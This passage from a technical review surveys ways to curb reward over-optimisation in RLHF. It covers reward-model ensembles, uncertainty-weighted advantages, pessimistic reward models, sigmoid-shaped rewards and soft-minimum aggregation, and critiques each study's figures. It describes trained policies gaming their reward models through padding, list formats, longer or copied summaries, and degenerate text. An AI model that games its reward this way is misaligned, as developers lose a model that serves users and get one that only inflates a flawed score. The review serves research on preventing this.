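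Over-optimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it, but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). With a single reward model, eliminating it required a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. Coste and colleagues also found that, during training with noisy labels, the ensemble's variance rose about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised the mean, but only about 20% under the variance penalty. We would expect this if a policy that maximises the mean finds answers that a few of the models overrate.

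In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data and more varied ensembles. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned five reward models from each. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

They first had to make the scores comparable. Preference data determine only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so one model may score every answer to a prompt 3 points higher than another model does. The minimum would then always come from the same model, and the variance would reflect the offset as well as real disagreement. To prevent this, they added a small penalty during reward-model training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

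The 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points on each task. Yet two models with different pretraining ranked different answers highest among the same 16 candidates more than half the time. Accuracy on held-out data is therefore a poor guide to how a reward model will behave under optimisation.

For summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n with a single reward model of 3 billion parameters beat the reference policy 85.3% of the time, as scored by a larger reward model. Averaging five models with the same pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining raised it to 90%. More cautious ways of combining the models added little. Taking the mean was usually the best method or close to it, and taking the minimum was worse overall. Subtracting the standard deviation from the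 mean was slightly better than the mean alone only for the smaller summarisation models.

The ensembles also failed to stop several kinds of reward hacking during reinforcement learning. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, but after training with the ensemble, roughly 50% of the model's answers were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes errors easier to avoid. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so there was little disagreement to penalise.

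### Why reward models share errors

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the part of the error that all models share from the part that is specific to each. Suppose model i's error on a response is $c + u_i$, where c is the shared part and the individual parts $u_i$ are independent with equal variance. For K models, the variance of the average score's error and the expected disagreement D are

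$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{K}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{K-1}{K}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

The shared part does not affect disagreement, so an ensemble can disagree more while being more accurate, as in this example with five models.

| Shared error variance | Individual error variance | Variance of the average's error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
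| 1 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Adding models reduces only the part of the error that is individual to each model. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, five models are as good as 1.67 independent ones, and no number of models is better than two independent ones.

A better formula for disagreement can't detect an error that every model shares. Suppose every model scores one answer at 5 and another at 3. The true rewards may be 5 and 3, or they may be 1 and 3, with every model overrating the first answer by 4. The scores are identical in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that an ensemble's own scores cannot identify the shared error without an outside measure of quality or further assumptions.

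More models or more data may not help either. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that an ensemble with a shared bias converges to the policy that is best for the biased average reward. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers reward models that are too simple to represent human preferences exactly. Even with unlimited training data, such a model learns only the best approximation for the responses in that data, which can be poor for the responses that an optimised policy writes. Several such models could all learn the same approximation and therefore agree with one another despite the error.

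Eisenstein and colleagues give a similar explanation for the hacks they found. Ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well when the choice between answers is close but underestimate it far from the training data, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study of language reward models by Gleave and Irving, which found only a weak relation between an ensemble's estimated uncertainty and its error.

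### Weighting responses by reliability

Training several large reward models takes a lot of compute, so Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, estimate uncertainty with a single model. It predicts a range of quantiles for the rating a response would receive, and the median serves as the reward. The researchers set aside 20% of the training data and use a form of conformal prediction to choose how many quantiles an interval must span to contain at least 90% of the ratings in that set. A wide interval marks the reward as unreliable.

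The method uses these widths in GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. GRPO normally divides the difference by the group's standard deviation to get the response's advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages it. Pan and colleagues replace this with

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma_i^2}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mu}{s},$$

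where μ is the group's average reward, $\sigma_i^2$ is the noise variance implied by the width of response i's interval, and s² is the variance of the group's rewards minus the average noise variance. A small positive floor keeps s² above zero.

In one example, a user asks for a brief, practical tip. The reward model scores a good response 8 and a padded one 20, and the average score of the four responses is 9. Under ordinary GRPO, the padded response has an advantage of +1.66 and the good one −0.15, so training makes the good response less likely.

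The new formula fixes only part of this. Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the padded response and 1 for each of the others. The padded response's advantage falls to about +0.40, but the good response's also falls, from −0.15 to −0.22, because the padded response still raises the average. If the padded response's noise variance is above about 173, s² drops to its floor and the whole group has almost no influence on training. Unlike a variance penalty, the weighting also moves the advantage of an uncertain, low-scoring response towards zero, so training discourages that response less.

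Pan and colleagues tested their uncertainty estimates on three sets of rated responses. For each method, they selected the half of the test responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty and measured how much of the variation in ratings the method's predictions explained (R²).

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate, random half | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
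| Deep ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Best competing method | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| Pan and colleagues | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

The new method was the most accurate on all three, though its lead over the best competitor was small. The measure also does not distinguish between better predictions of ratings in general and better estimates of which predictions to trust. The paper's abstract reports a reduction in reward hacking, but the experiments did not test this because they trained no policy on these rewards. The researchers list reinforcement learning with the method as future work.

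### What calibration can establish

If new responses come from the same distribution as the calibration set, intervals of this kind contain the observed rating at least 90% of the time on average, even if the reward model is poor. But best-of-100 sampling draws about ten responses whose intervals miss the rating, and choosing the highest score favours the ones that the model overrates.

The guarantee also fails when the policy changes. Suppose one response in 10,000 contains an exploit and the interval always misses the true rating of such responses. This barely affects average coverage in the calibration set. If training then makes the policy use the exploit half the time, coverage falls from 90% to about 45%. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives a bound in which reward-model error is likewise amplified as the policy moves towards responses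 that were rare in the reward model's training data. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift could make their intervals unreliable, and suggest recalibrating during training.

Calibration also depends on the quality of the ratings. If people overrate long answers, a well-calibrated interval will contain their inflated ratings and may be narrow because the raters agree. Comparisons also lose information because, as Hahami and colleagues point out, the usual training method treats a preference held with 51% confidence the same as one held with 99%. They recommend collecting the confidence levels and training with a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities.

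### Discounting uncertain rewards in small environments

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, tests an uncertainty discount on agents that learn in simple environments. Five estimators predict the long-run value of each action, and three simulated annotators rate its reward. With the settings in the experiments, the agent ranks actions by

$$J = \frac{\mu}{1+\sigma_m+\sigma_h},$$

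where μ is the average predicted value, $\sigma_m$ is the standard deviation across the estimators and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation across the annotators. A predicted value of 20 with a combined deviation of 3 counts as 5, so the agent prefers a certain 6. However, the formula works as intended only for positive values. An action with a value of −10 and a combined deviation of 4 counts as −2, so uncertainty makes a harmful action look better.

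The main tests use grids in which the agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching a goal and loses 0.1 per step. Trap squares give an observed reward of 4 per visit, although the true objective penalises them. On a 10 × 10 grid with three traps, an ordinary deep Q-learning agent averaged 4,289.5 trap visits in the last 100 episodes of each of ten runs. The discounting agent averaged 274, or 93.6% fewer. Three other algorithms, which penalise unfamiliar actions or restrict changes to the policy, did no better than ordinary Q-learning.

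These figures show that the agent mostly avoided the traps, but it seems to have done little else. Its average observed reward on this grid was 1.23 per episode, while the shortest route to the goal would earn about 8.2. On a 6 × 6 grid, its true return was −4.0, compared with −19.8 for ordinary Q-learning, but an agent that wandered for all 40 permitted steps would also get −4.0. But the agent's observed return of 9.1 on the same grid suggests it reached the goal, which is hard to reconcile with a true return of −4.0.

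The simulation also made $\sigma_h$ high exactly where the reward was wrong, because it gave one annotator's ratings a standard deviation of 1.0 at the traps and 0.2 everywhere else. When Singha removed this signal but kept the discount for disagreement among the value estimators, trap visits on the small grid rose from about 0 to 4, compared with 16.2 for ordinary Q-learning. The discount for estimator disagreement therefore helped too. But that disagreement faded as the agent became familiar with the traps, while the annotators' disagreement stayed high. When the agent estimated both kinds of uncertainty but didn't use them to discount rewards, it still visited traps 13.5 times.

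Singha also ran the method on two simulated walking robots. In one task, standard algorithms reached returns of about 350, while the discounting agent stayed near 110, the level of a reference policy trained to avoid jerky movements. Singha interprets the higher returns as exploitation of the simulator. But a return close to the reference is weak evidence of good walking, because an agent that had learnt slowly could get a similar return.

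### A pessimistic reward model

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build caution into the reward model itself. They start with an ordinary reward model and fine-tune it against best-of-n sampling, usually with n = 64. In each round, the system samples n answers, picks the one with the highest score, and adjusts the reward model to reduce that answer's lead over the reference policy's answers. The reward model must also keep predicting the human comparisons. The whole objective is

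$$\min_r\ \Bigl\{\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}n}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]+w\,L(r)\Bigr\},$$

where L is the prediction error on the comparisons and a smaller weight w means more pessimism. An answer keeps a high score only if lowering it would make the model fit the comparisons noticeably worse. No separate estimate of uncertainty is necessary, because the range of reward models that fit the data serves the same purpose.

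The researchers then trained 1-billion-parameter policies to summarise Reddit posts, with and without a KL penalty. They used Qwen2.5, a 32-billion-parameter language model, to judge whether each summary was better than one written by a person.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
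| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to very poor summaries and the pessimistic one did not. This is strong evidence that the fine-tuning removed errors that reinforcement learning would have exploited. But the pessimistic model's best result is only 0.6 percentage points above the ordinary model's result with a KL penalty, so the method replaced the penalty without clearly improving on it.

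Xu and colleagues argue that a KL penalty adds needless caution when the reward is already pessimistic, because it rules out good policies that are far from the reference. The fall from 40.8% to 36.0% fits this argument but doesn't show that every KL penalty is harmful. A weaker one might have lowered performance less, as it did for Coste and colleagues. Staying close to the reference also isn't reliably safe. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative offline training can increase reward hacking in later online training.

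The theoretical guarantee applies to best-of-n sampling, which at n = 64 stays within about 3.2 nats of the reference policy, and not to the policy that won 40.8% of comparisons. It assumes that the true reward is among those the model can represent, and it compares the result only with policies that the preference data cover. If raters consistently prefer longer answers, lowering the score of a long answer would contradict the data, so this kind of pessimism would leave the error in place.

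Results were clearer on a second task, in which the policy had to continue film reviews with positive sentiment. The same language model labelled the training comparisons and scored the final text, so the measure is exact. The pessimistic method scored 98.3%, compared with 91.8% for ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and 95.0% for the best competing method. But sentiment is much simpler than overall quality, and a reward model can probably represent it well.

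### How the studies measure true reward

A judge that shares the reward model's errors can hide over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues used two judges, a larger T5 model that was trained on the same preference data and a prompted PaLM 2 model that was not. PaLM 2 detected more cases in which further training made the answers worse. The same concern applies to Xu and colleagues' summaries, because Qwen2.5 may overrate some of the same features as the reward model.

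The gold model in Coste and colleagues' experiment measures exactly the reward that the proxies were trained to predict. But the label errors in the experiment were random, whereas human raters may consistently favour a particular feature, such as length. The experiment therefore tests the errors that ensembles handle best, which may be why Coste and colleagues' conclusions are more optimistic than Eisenstein and colleagues'. Singha's grids also have an exact true reward, but success there shows only that the discount works when disagreement identifies the flaw. The language-model experiments are better evidence of whether disagreement does this in practice, even though their judges are imperfect.

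Afrin and Shihab show that noise in a judge causes the opposite problem. If a judge's scores have an independent error with a variance of 0.5, all reward models measured against it appear to share an extra error of that variance. They suggest measuring the reward models against two judges and calculating the covariance between the two sets of apparent errors, which cancels each judge's own noise. This works only if the judges' errors are independent of each other and of the reward models' errors, so they recommend combining different kinds of measure, such as an exact checker and a separate language model. Eisenstein and colleagues' two judges would not meet this condition, because one was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models.

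## What happens when the reward is capped or made to level off?

A penalty on disagreement between reward models can't lower a bad answer's score when every model makes the same mistake. Capping the reward needs no estimate of uncertainty, because the developer decides in advance that scores above some level earn little or no extra reward, whether they come from excellent answers or from exploits.

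### Clipping, log-sigmoid and sigmoid

Clipping replaces every score above an upper limit with that limit, and often raises very low scores to a lower limit. Two smoother transforms use the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises from 0 to 1. Both start from a centred score, x = r − r_ref, where r is the reward model's score for an answer and r_ref is its score for a reference answer to the same prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues use log σ(x) as the reward. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use σ(x) and call the method Preference as Reward.

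| Centred score (x) | Clipped at ±2 | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | −2 | −8.00 | 0.0003 |
| −4 | −2 | −4.02 | 0.018 |
| −2 | −2 | −2.13 | 0.119 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.69 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.13 | 0.881 |
| 4 | 2 | −0.02 | 0.982 |
| 8 | 2 | −0.0003 | 0.9997 |

Raising the reward from 2 to 8 adds nothing to the clipped reward and only about 0.12 to the sigmoid and 0.13 to the log-sigmoid. The two smooth transforms differ at the low end, where going from −8 to −2 adds 5.9 to the log-sigmoid but only 0.12 to the sigmoid. Training with the log-sigmoid therefore concentrates on the worst answers, and training with the sigmoid on answers about as good as the reference.

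Reward models that learn from comparisons are usually trained on the assumption that σ(r − r′) is the probability that a person prefers an answer scored r to one scored r′. If x is the centred score, meaning the answer's score minus the reference's, then the sigmoid reward σ(x) is the reward model's estimate of the chance that the answer beats the reference. A centred score of 2 means a chance of about 88%. Fu and colleagues average this chance over several reference answers.

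The logarithm in the other transform comes from Bayes' rule. Wang and colleagues call an answer "good" if a person would prefer it to the reference, and suppose that the developer wants to sample only good answers from the reference policy. Bayes' rule then multiplies each answer's probability by σ(x), the probability that it is good, and rescales. A softmax at τ = 1 multiplies probabilities by the exponential of the reward, so the reward must be log σ(x).

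The earlier example had 1,000 ordinary actions and one flawed action that scores 10 higher. With the ordinary actions at x = 0 and τ = 1, the flawed action gets 96% of the probability under the raw score and 0.2% under the log-sigmoid. The log-sigmoid can raise an action's probability by at most a factor of about 2 here, because σ(x) is at most 1 and averages about one half under the reference policy. A quantiliser limits probabilities in the same way. If comparisons had no randomness and the reference answer were at the 85th percentile, the log-sigmoid at τ = 1 would be exactly a 15% quantiliser.

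The ceiling rises quickly as the temperature falls. At τ = 0.05 the flawed action gets 99.9% under the log-sigmoid and 96% under the sigmoid, so levelling off the reward does not remove the need to choose a temperature.

A cap must also apply to each answer's score, not to the average. Suppose an exploit scores a million. If the developer caps the average score at 10, the policy can reach the cap by using the exploit once in 100,000 answers. This adds almost nothing to the KL divergence, and the policy then gains nothing by improving its other answers. Kwa and colleagues point out that applying a sigmoid to the average reward causes this problem when errors are heavy-tailed.

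### Where to put the centre

The scores for each prompt can carry an arbitrary offset, which also made ensemble members hard to compare. An offset of 5 would shift all of a prompt's answers along the sigmoid, whose slope falls from 0.25 at x = 0 to 0.007 at x = 5. A policy would then learn almost nothing from that prompt. Subtracting a reference score removes the offset.

The reference then sets the level at which extra reward stops counting. Wang and colleagues recommend a reference answer that is good, within the model's reach, and in a range where the reward model's predictions are meaningful. For harmlessness, they use variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sample 64 answers to each prompt from the starting model and use the estimated 85th percentile of their scores. If the reference is far too high, the log-sigmoid is almost a straight line over the scores the policy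 can reach, so it gives no protection against over-optimisation.

Fu and colleagues use ordinary answers from the starting model as references, so the policy begins near x = 0, where the sigmoid is steepest. One reference answer per prompt worked about as well as ten, while a sigmoid with no centring did much worse. They also tried a steeper sigmoid shifted 3 points to the right. With this version, the policy's win rate rose more slowly at first, and reward hacking appeared later in training.

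Where zero falls also matters when rewards add up over steps. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) studied reward models that score each step of a solution, which a language model can exploit by repeating unnecessary steps. If every step scores 0.9, a hundred steps total ten times as much as ten steps, and capping each step at 0.5 doesn't change that ratio. The paper's clipping method subtracts a threshold from each score and then caps the result at zero. Steps that score below the threshold get a negative reward and all others get zero, so adding steps can't raise the total.

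### How a bounded reward steadies the value estimate

PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm in most of these experiments, trains a second network, the critic, alongside the policy. The critic predicts how much reward a partly written answer will earn. Training reinforces choices that led to more reward than predicted and discourages those that led to less. The critic learns by minimising squared error, so an error of 10 counts a hundred times as much as an error of 1.

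Fu and colleagues argue that very large rewards make the critic's target vary too much to learn well, and that the critic's errors then distort the policy's updates and make them too aggressive. They prove that if the reward at each step is between −1 and 1, the variance of the total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. Their experiments use γ = 0.999, so the bound is one million, which is far too loose to be useful. A simpler and better argument is that the sigmoid reward arrives once, at the end of the answer, and lies between 0 and 1, so its variance can't exceed one quarter. The KL penalty adds some variation, but usually little when its coefficient is small. In their training runs, the critic's loss was steadier with the sigmoid than with the raw score.

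### Experiments with Gemma2-2B

For their main comparison, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model, on good answers from the UltraFeedback dataset. They trained a reward model to roughly 70% accuracy on about 33,000 comparisons, then trained the policy with PPO for one pass through the prompts. They used DeepSeek-V3, a much larger language model, to judge the results on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 gives a length-adjusted win rate against the starting model, and MT-Bench gives a score out of 10.

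| Reward used in training | Length-controlled win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Standardised (running mean and standard deviation) | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Min-max (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
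| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

Training on the raw score ruined the model's answers. Asked for help with a presentation on chip design in aerospace, one policy trained this way began its answer "In enchanting architectural mosaics, fuse captivating cosmic threads". The researchers also tested three methods that change the reward model instead of transforming its output. Averaging the weights of five reward models gave a win rate of 60.7%, and the other two methods had win rates of 0%.

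Clipping probably failed because the cap moved. As the policy found higher-scoring answers, the running mean rose, and the cap rose with it. In separate runs with a fixed cap, such as 5, a lower cap reduced reward hacking. Standardising also failed, even though it keeps typical rewards small, so a small reward scale can't fully explain why the sigmoid worked.

Min-max scaling is harder to interpret because it doesn't level off. It divides every score by the range seen so far. If that range is 20 points, this has the same effect on the trade-off with KL divergence as multiplying the penalty's coefficient by 20, from 0.005 to 0.1. The sigmoid also makes the KL penalty at least four times as strong relative to the raw score, because its slope is never above one quarter. Fu and colleagues found separately that raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate with the raw score.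 Some of the gap in the table may therefore come from a stronger effective KL penalty, and a fairer test would tune the coefficient for each method.

Levelling off seems to help when training goes on for longer. In a second pass through the data, the win rates of min-max scaling and the averaged reward model fell, while the sigmoid's stayed high. A likely reason is that the reward model is less reliable at high scores. Its predicted chance that a response beats the reference matched DeepSeek-V3's judgements up to about 0.8, and matched them less well above that. A prediction of 0.8 corresponds to a centred score of only 1.4, where the sigmoid still has about two-thirds of its maximum slope, so most of the levelling off happens in the range where the scores are unreliable.

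The table compares models after a fixed amount of training, which exaggerates the benefit to a developer who can stop at the right time. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid does little to raise the best win rate reached during training. Its main advantage is keeping performance near that peak for longer. The training reward also flattens during this period, so a developer can use it as a signal to stop without running outside evaluations.

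The log-sigmoid's result of 47.6% looks poor beside Wang and colleagues' own findings. They trained a small PaLM-2 model to be helpful, harmless or both, and the log-sigmoid gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than the raw score, especially when they combined the two rewards. But they varied the KL coefficient, while Fu and colleagues kept it low. In the table, the log-sigmoid was also centred on the 85th percentile and the sigmoid on ordinary answers, so we can't tell whether the logarithm or the centre caused the difference in results.

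*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, a workshop paper by Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), provides weaker evidence. It uses a transform borrowed from economics, in which scores above a threshold grow only logarithmically and shortfalls below it count double. The researchers applied this to a harmlessness reward, added the result to an ordinary helpfulness reward, and trained a 2-billion-parameter model. Counting ties as half, a language-model judge preferred this model to the baseline 61% of the time on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. With the double penalty alone, the figures were 57% and 59%. With the levelling off alone, the helpfulness figure fell to 27%, because the model often avoided answering. Most of the benefit therefore came from the heavier penalty on harmful answers, and the paper includes no test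 of whether simply giving harmlessness more weight would work as well.

### Other models and GRPO

Fu and colleagues also compared the sigmoid with the raw score on four models, using a different dataset of human preferences and GPT-5-nano as the judge. Under PPO, raw-score training collapsed on Gemma2-9B, where the win rate fell to zero, and on Llama3.1-8B, where the sigmoid kept the win rate above 60%. Both rewards worked on Qwen3-4B. Results were similar under A2C, a simpler algorithm that also has a critic, except that Llama3.1-8B was stable with either reward. Gemma2-2B ended at about 40% with the raw score and 74% with the sigmoid. Two of the researchers also judged 200 pairs of answers from the sigmoid runs and preferred the trained policy 70% and 71.5% of the time, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%. This supports GPT-5-nano's overall win rate for the sigmoid, but they did not check its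 judgements on the raw-score runs.

The sigmoid made less difference under GRPO, which has no critic. On Llama3.1-8B, the win rate with the raw score fell from about 68% to 52%, while with the sigmoid it ended near 62%. Gemma2-2B was stable with both rewards, and on Qwen3-4B the raw score did slightly better, with 84% to the sigmoid's 81%. DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs and has no reward to transform, reached about 74% on Llama3.1-8B, higher than GRPO with either reward.

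Fu and colleagues take the smaller effect as support for their view that the sigmoid works mainly by steadying the critic. Another possible explanation is that GRPO standardises rewards within each group. *ViRA* (2026) proves that shifting all of a group's rewards or multiplying them by a positive number changes nothing. A transform's curvature survives standardisation, as *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out, but standardisation enlarges the small differences that the curvature creates.

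Suppose four answers to a prompt have centred scores of 6, 7, 8 and 9. Their sigmoid rewards all lie between 0.9975 and 0.9999, so PPO, which standardises over a whole batch of prompts, would usually treat them as nearly equal. GRPO standardises over these four answers alone, which gives them advantages of −1.65, 0.05, 0.68 and 0.91. The raw scores would give −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Under GRPO, the sigmoid therefore lowers the highest-scoring answer's advantage from 1.34 to 0.91, which still reinforces it substantially.

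*ViRA* gives an extreme case in which one of 12 correct answers in a group incurs a tiny extra cost. GRPO gives that answer an advantage of −3.32 however small the cost is, while a wrong answer in a group that is half correct gets −1. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) attributes reward hacking in image generation to this magnification of small score differences. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports advantages with magnitudes of 5 to 9 when language-model agents received an extra reward for prediction, and concludes that a bounded reward term can still dominate the updates. A developer who wants a cap to limit GRPO's updates must therefore also change the standardisation, for example by dividing by one scale for the whole batch.

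### Bending the reward the other way

A reward that levels off is the wrong shape for systems that sample several answers and return the best, provided the reward model is reliable. Suppose one policy always writes answers at the 70th percentile of the reference policy's scores, while another writes half its answers at the 40th percentile and half at the 100th. Both average 70. With best-of-4, the first policy still gets 70, but the second gets about 96, because it returns a poor answer only when all four samples are poor.

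*InfAlign* works out which reward to train on in such cases. It first replaces each score with its rank u among the reference policy's answers, estimated from 100 samples per prompt. This is itself a cap, since an answer that beats all 100 gets a rank of 1 however large its lead. It also resembles the sigmoid reward, except that each comparison counts as a win or a loss and not as a probability. The method then applies a second transform to the rank. For best-of-4, the researchers calculated the best one numerically and found that

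$$\Phi(u) = e^{10u}$$

does almost as well. Going from the 90th percentile to the top adds 55 times as much reward as going from the 50th to the 60th. The policy therefore learns to write some outstanding answers, even if others get worse.

The opposite case is an attacker who asks the same harmful question many times and keeps the worst answer. For four attempts, a good transform is −e^(−10u), which levels off at high ranks. This is the exponential utility from the discussion of variance, with a = 10, and the best-of-4 transform is its risk-seeking counterpart.

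In tests with PaLM-2 models, training on the exponential transform gave best-of-4 win rates up to 3% higher than the best competing method on helpfulness and up to 8% on summaries. The levelling-off version improved results against repeated attacks by up to 5%. However, the judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference datasets, so it may share some of the training reward's errors. The theory assumes that the reward used in training is the one that matters. If the highest-ranked answers are often exploits, the exponential transform rewards them most and best-of-n then selects them. The transform seems safest where a reliable checker picks the final answer, as in mathematics or programming.

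### What capping costs

A cap discards information about the true reward when that reward is extreme. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a few very large gains and losses can decide the overall result, but an agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to consider their size.

Suppose a trade gains 1 unit 99% of the time and loses 200 units 1% of the time, so it loses 1.01 units on average. If the developer clips rewards to between −1 and 1, the 200-unit loss counts as a loss of 1, the trade appears to gain 0.98 units on average, and the agent takes it. The same agent turns down the reverse trade, which usually loses 1 unit but gains 1.01 on average.

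The smooth transforms lead to different mistakes. With doing nothing as the reference, the first trade is worth 0.72 under the sigmoid and doing nothing is worth 0.5, so the agent takes the losing trade, as it does with clipping. Under the log-sigmoid, which still counts large losses almost in full, the trade is worth −2.3 and doing nothing is worth −0.69, so the agent declines it. The agent also declines the profitable reverse trade, which is worth −1.3. An agent with a log-sigmoid reward therefore avoids rare large losses but also misses rare large gains.

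Capping does less harm when the reward is only a rough measure of what the designers want. Kwa and colleagues mention Atari games, where researchers commonly clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. Most reward models for language are also rough measures, and their highest scores are often the least reliable. Differences between very low scores can be worth keeping, though. If a reward model gives a clumsy answer −4 and a dangerous one −40, the sigmoid turns these into nearly equal rewards of 0.018 and practically 0, while the log-sigmoid keeps them about 36 points apart.

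## How can caution be built in when there are several objectives?

A reward often combines several objectives. A developer might score medical answers for accuracy, clarity and safety, but the scores have to be combined into one number for training. Developers usually take a plain average, which lets a high score on one objective offset a failure on another.

Suppose three answers have the scores below, where 0 is just acceptable.

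| Accuracy, clarity, safety | Mean | Mean minus half the variance | Soft minimum (k = 1) | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, −3 | 1.67 | −3.78 | −1.90 | −3 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7, 1, 1 | 3 | −1 | 1.40 | 1 |

The mean ranks the unsafe first answer above the second, which is acceptable in every respect. The other three rules reverse that order. Variance here measures how unevenly an answer does across the objectives, and penalising it has the same flaw as it does with gambles. It gives the third answer a lower value than the second, even though the third is equal on two objectives and better on the other. The minimum gives both answers the same value, so the third gains nothing from its extra accuracy.

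The soft minimum gives it some credit. For M objectives with scores $x_1, \dots, x_M$, it is

$$-\frac{1}{k}\log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{-k x_j}\right).$$

This is the certainty equivalent under exponential utility, with objectives in place of possible outcomes, so a larger k again moves it from the mean towards the lowest score. The soft minimum rises whenever any score rises, but it can exceed the lowest score by at most (log M)/k, which is 1.10 here. However accurate and clear the first answer becomes, its soft minimum stays at about −1.90 unless the answer also becomes safer.

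Ranking answers by the soft minimum is the same as ranking them by the sum of $-e^{-kx}$ over the objectives. Other concave transforms, such as the log-sigmoid in the earlier example of helpfulness and harmlessness, work similarly.

All of these rules need scores on comparable scales. If the developer divided every safety score by ten, the first answer's soft minimum would be 0.77 and the second's 0.60, so the unsafe answer would again score higher.

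### The split exponential-log transform

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, tested an early version of this idea on small simulated tasks. They transformed the agent's value for each objective before adding the results:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases}\log(1+x) & \text{if } x > 0\\ 1-e^{-x} & \text{if } x \le 0.\end{cases}$$

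Each further gain on an objective adds less to the score, though it always adds something, while the penalty for a loss grows exponentially with its size. A loss of 1 on one objective needs a gain of 4.6 on another to offset it. A loss of 2 needs a gain of 594, and a loss of 3 needs about 194 million. A value of zero still scores zero, so the agent can compare every action with doing nothing.

*Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, an earlier workshop paper by Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, connects this to Goodhart's law. If several measures are not closely correlated and none is allowed to dominate, the agent puts less pressure on any one of them.

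Each task had a performance objective and an "alignment" objective that penalised side effects. In the two Bottles tasks, the agent carries bottles along a corridor until it has delivered two. It can carry two at once, but then has a 10% chance of dropping one on a square along the way. It can pick up a dropped bottle in UnbreakableBottles, but not in BreakableBottles, where the bottle breaks. The evaluation deducts 50 points for each bottle left behind. The main comparison was with a threshold method by Vamplew and colleagues, which first brings the alignment objective up to a set level and then maximises performance. The table gives average evaluation scores over 5,000 episodes of training and 100 repetitions.

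| Task | Plain sum | Threshold method | Split transform |
|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 1.48 | 1.81 | 6.54 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 28.76 | 27.09 | 27.99 |
| Doors | −0.47 | 3.87 | 4.38 |
| Sokoban | −14.97 | 10.76 | −10.29 |

The split transform's clearest success was in BreakableBottles. By the end of training, the best of the new transforms and the threshold method performed about equally, so the benefit came from fewer mistakes while learning. Smith and colleagues attribute this benefit to continuous feedback, since a threshold gives the agent no information about changes that don't cross it. They checked this explanation by rounding the alignment values before transforming them. Rounding to the nearest 1 lowered the BreakableBottles score to 4.08, and rounding to the nearest 100 lowered it to 1.39.

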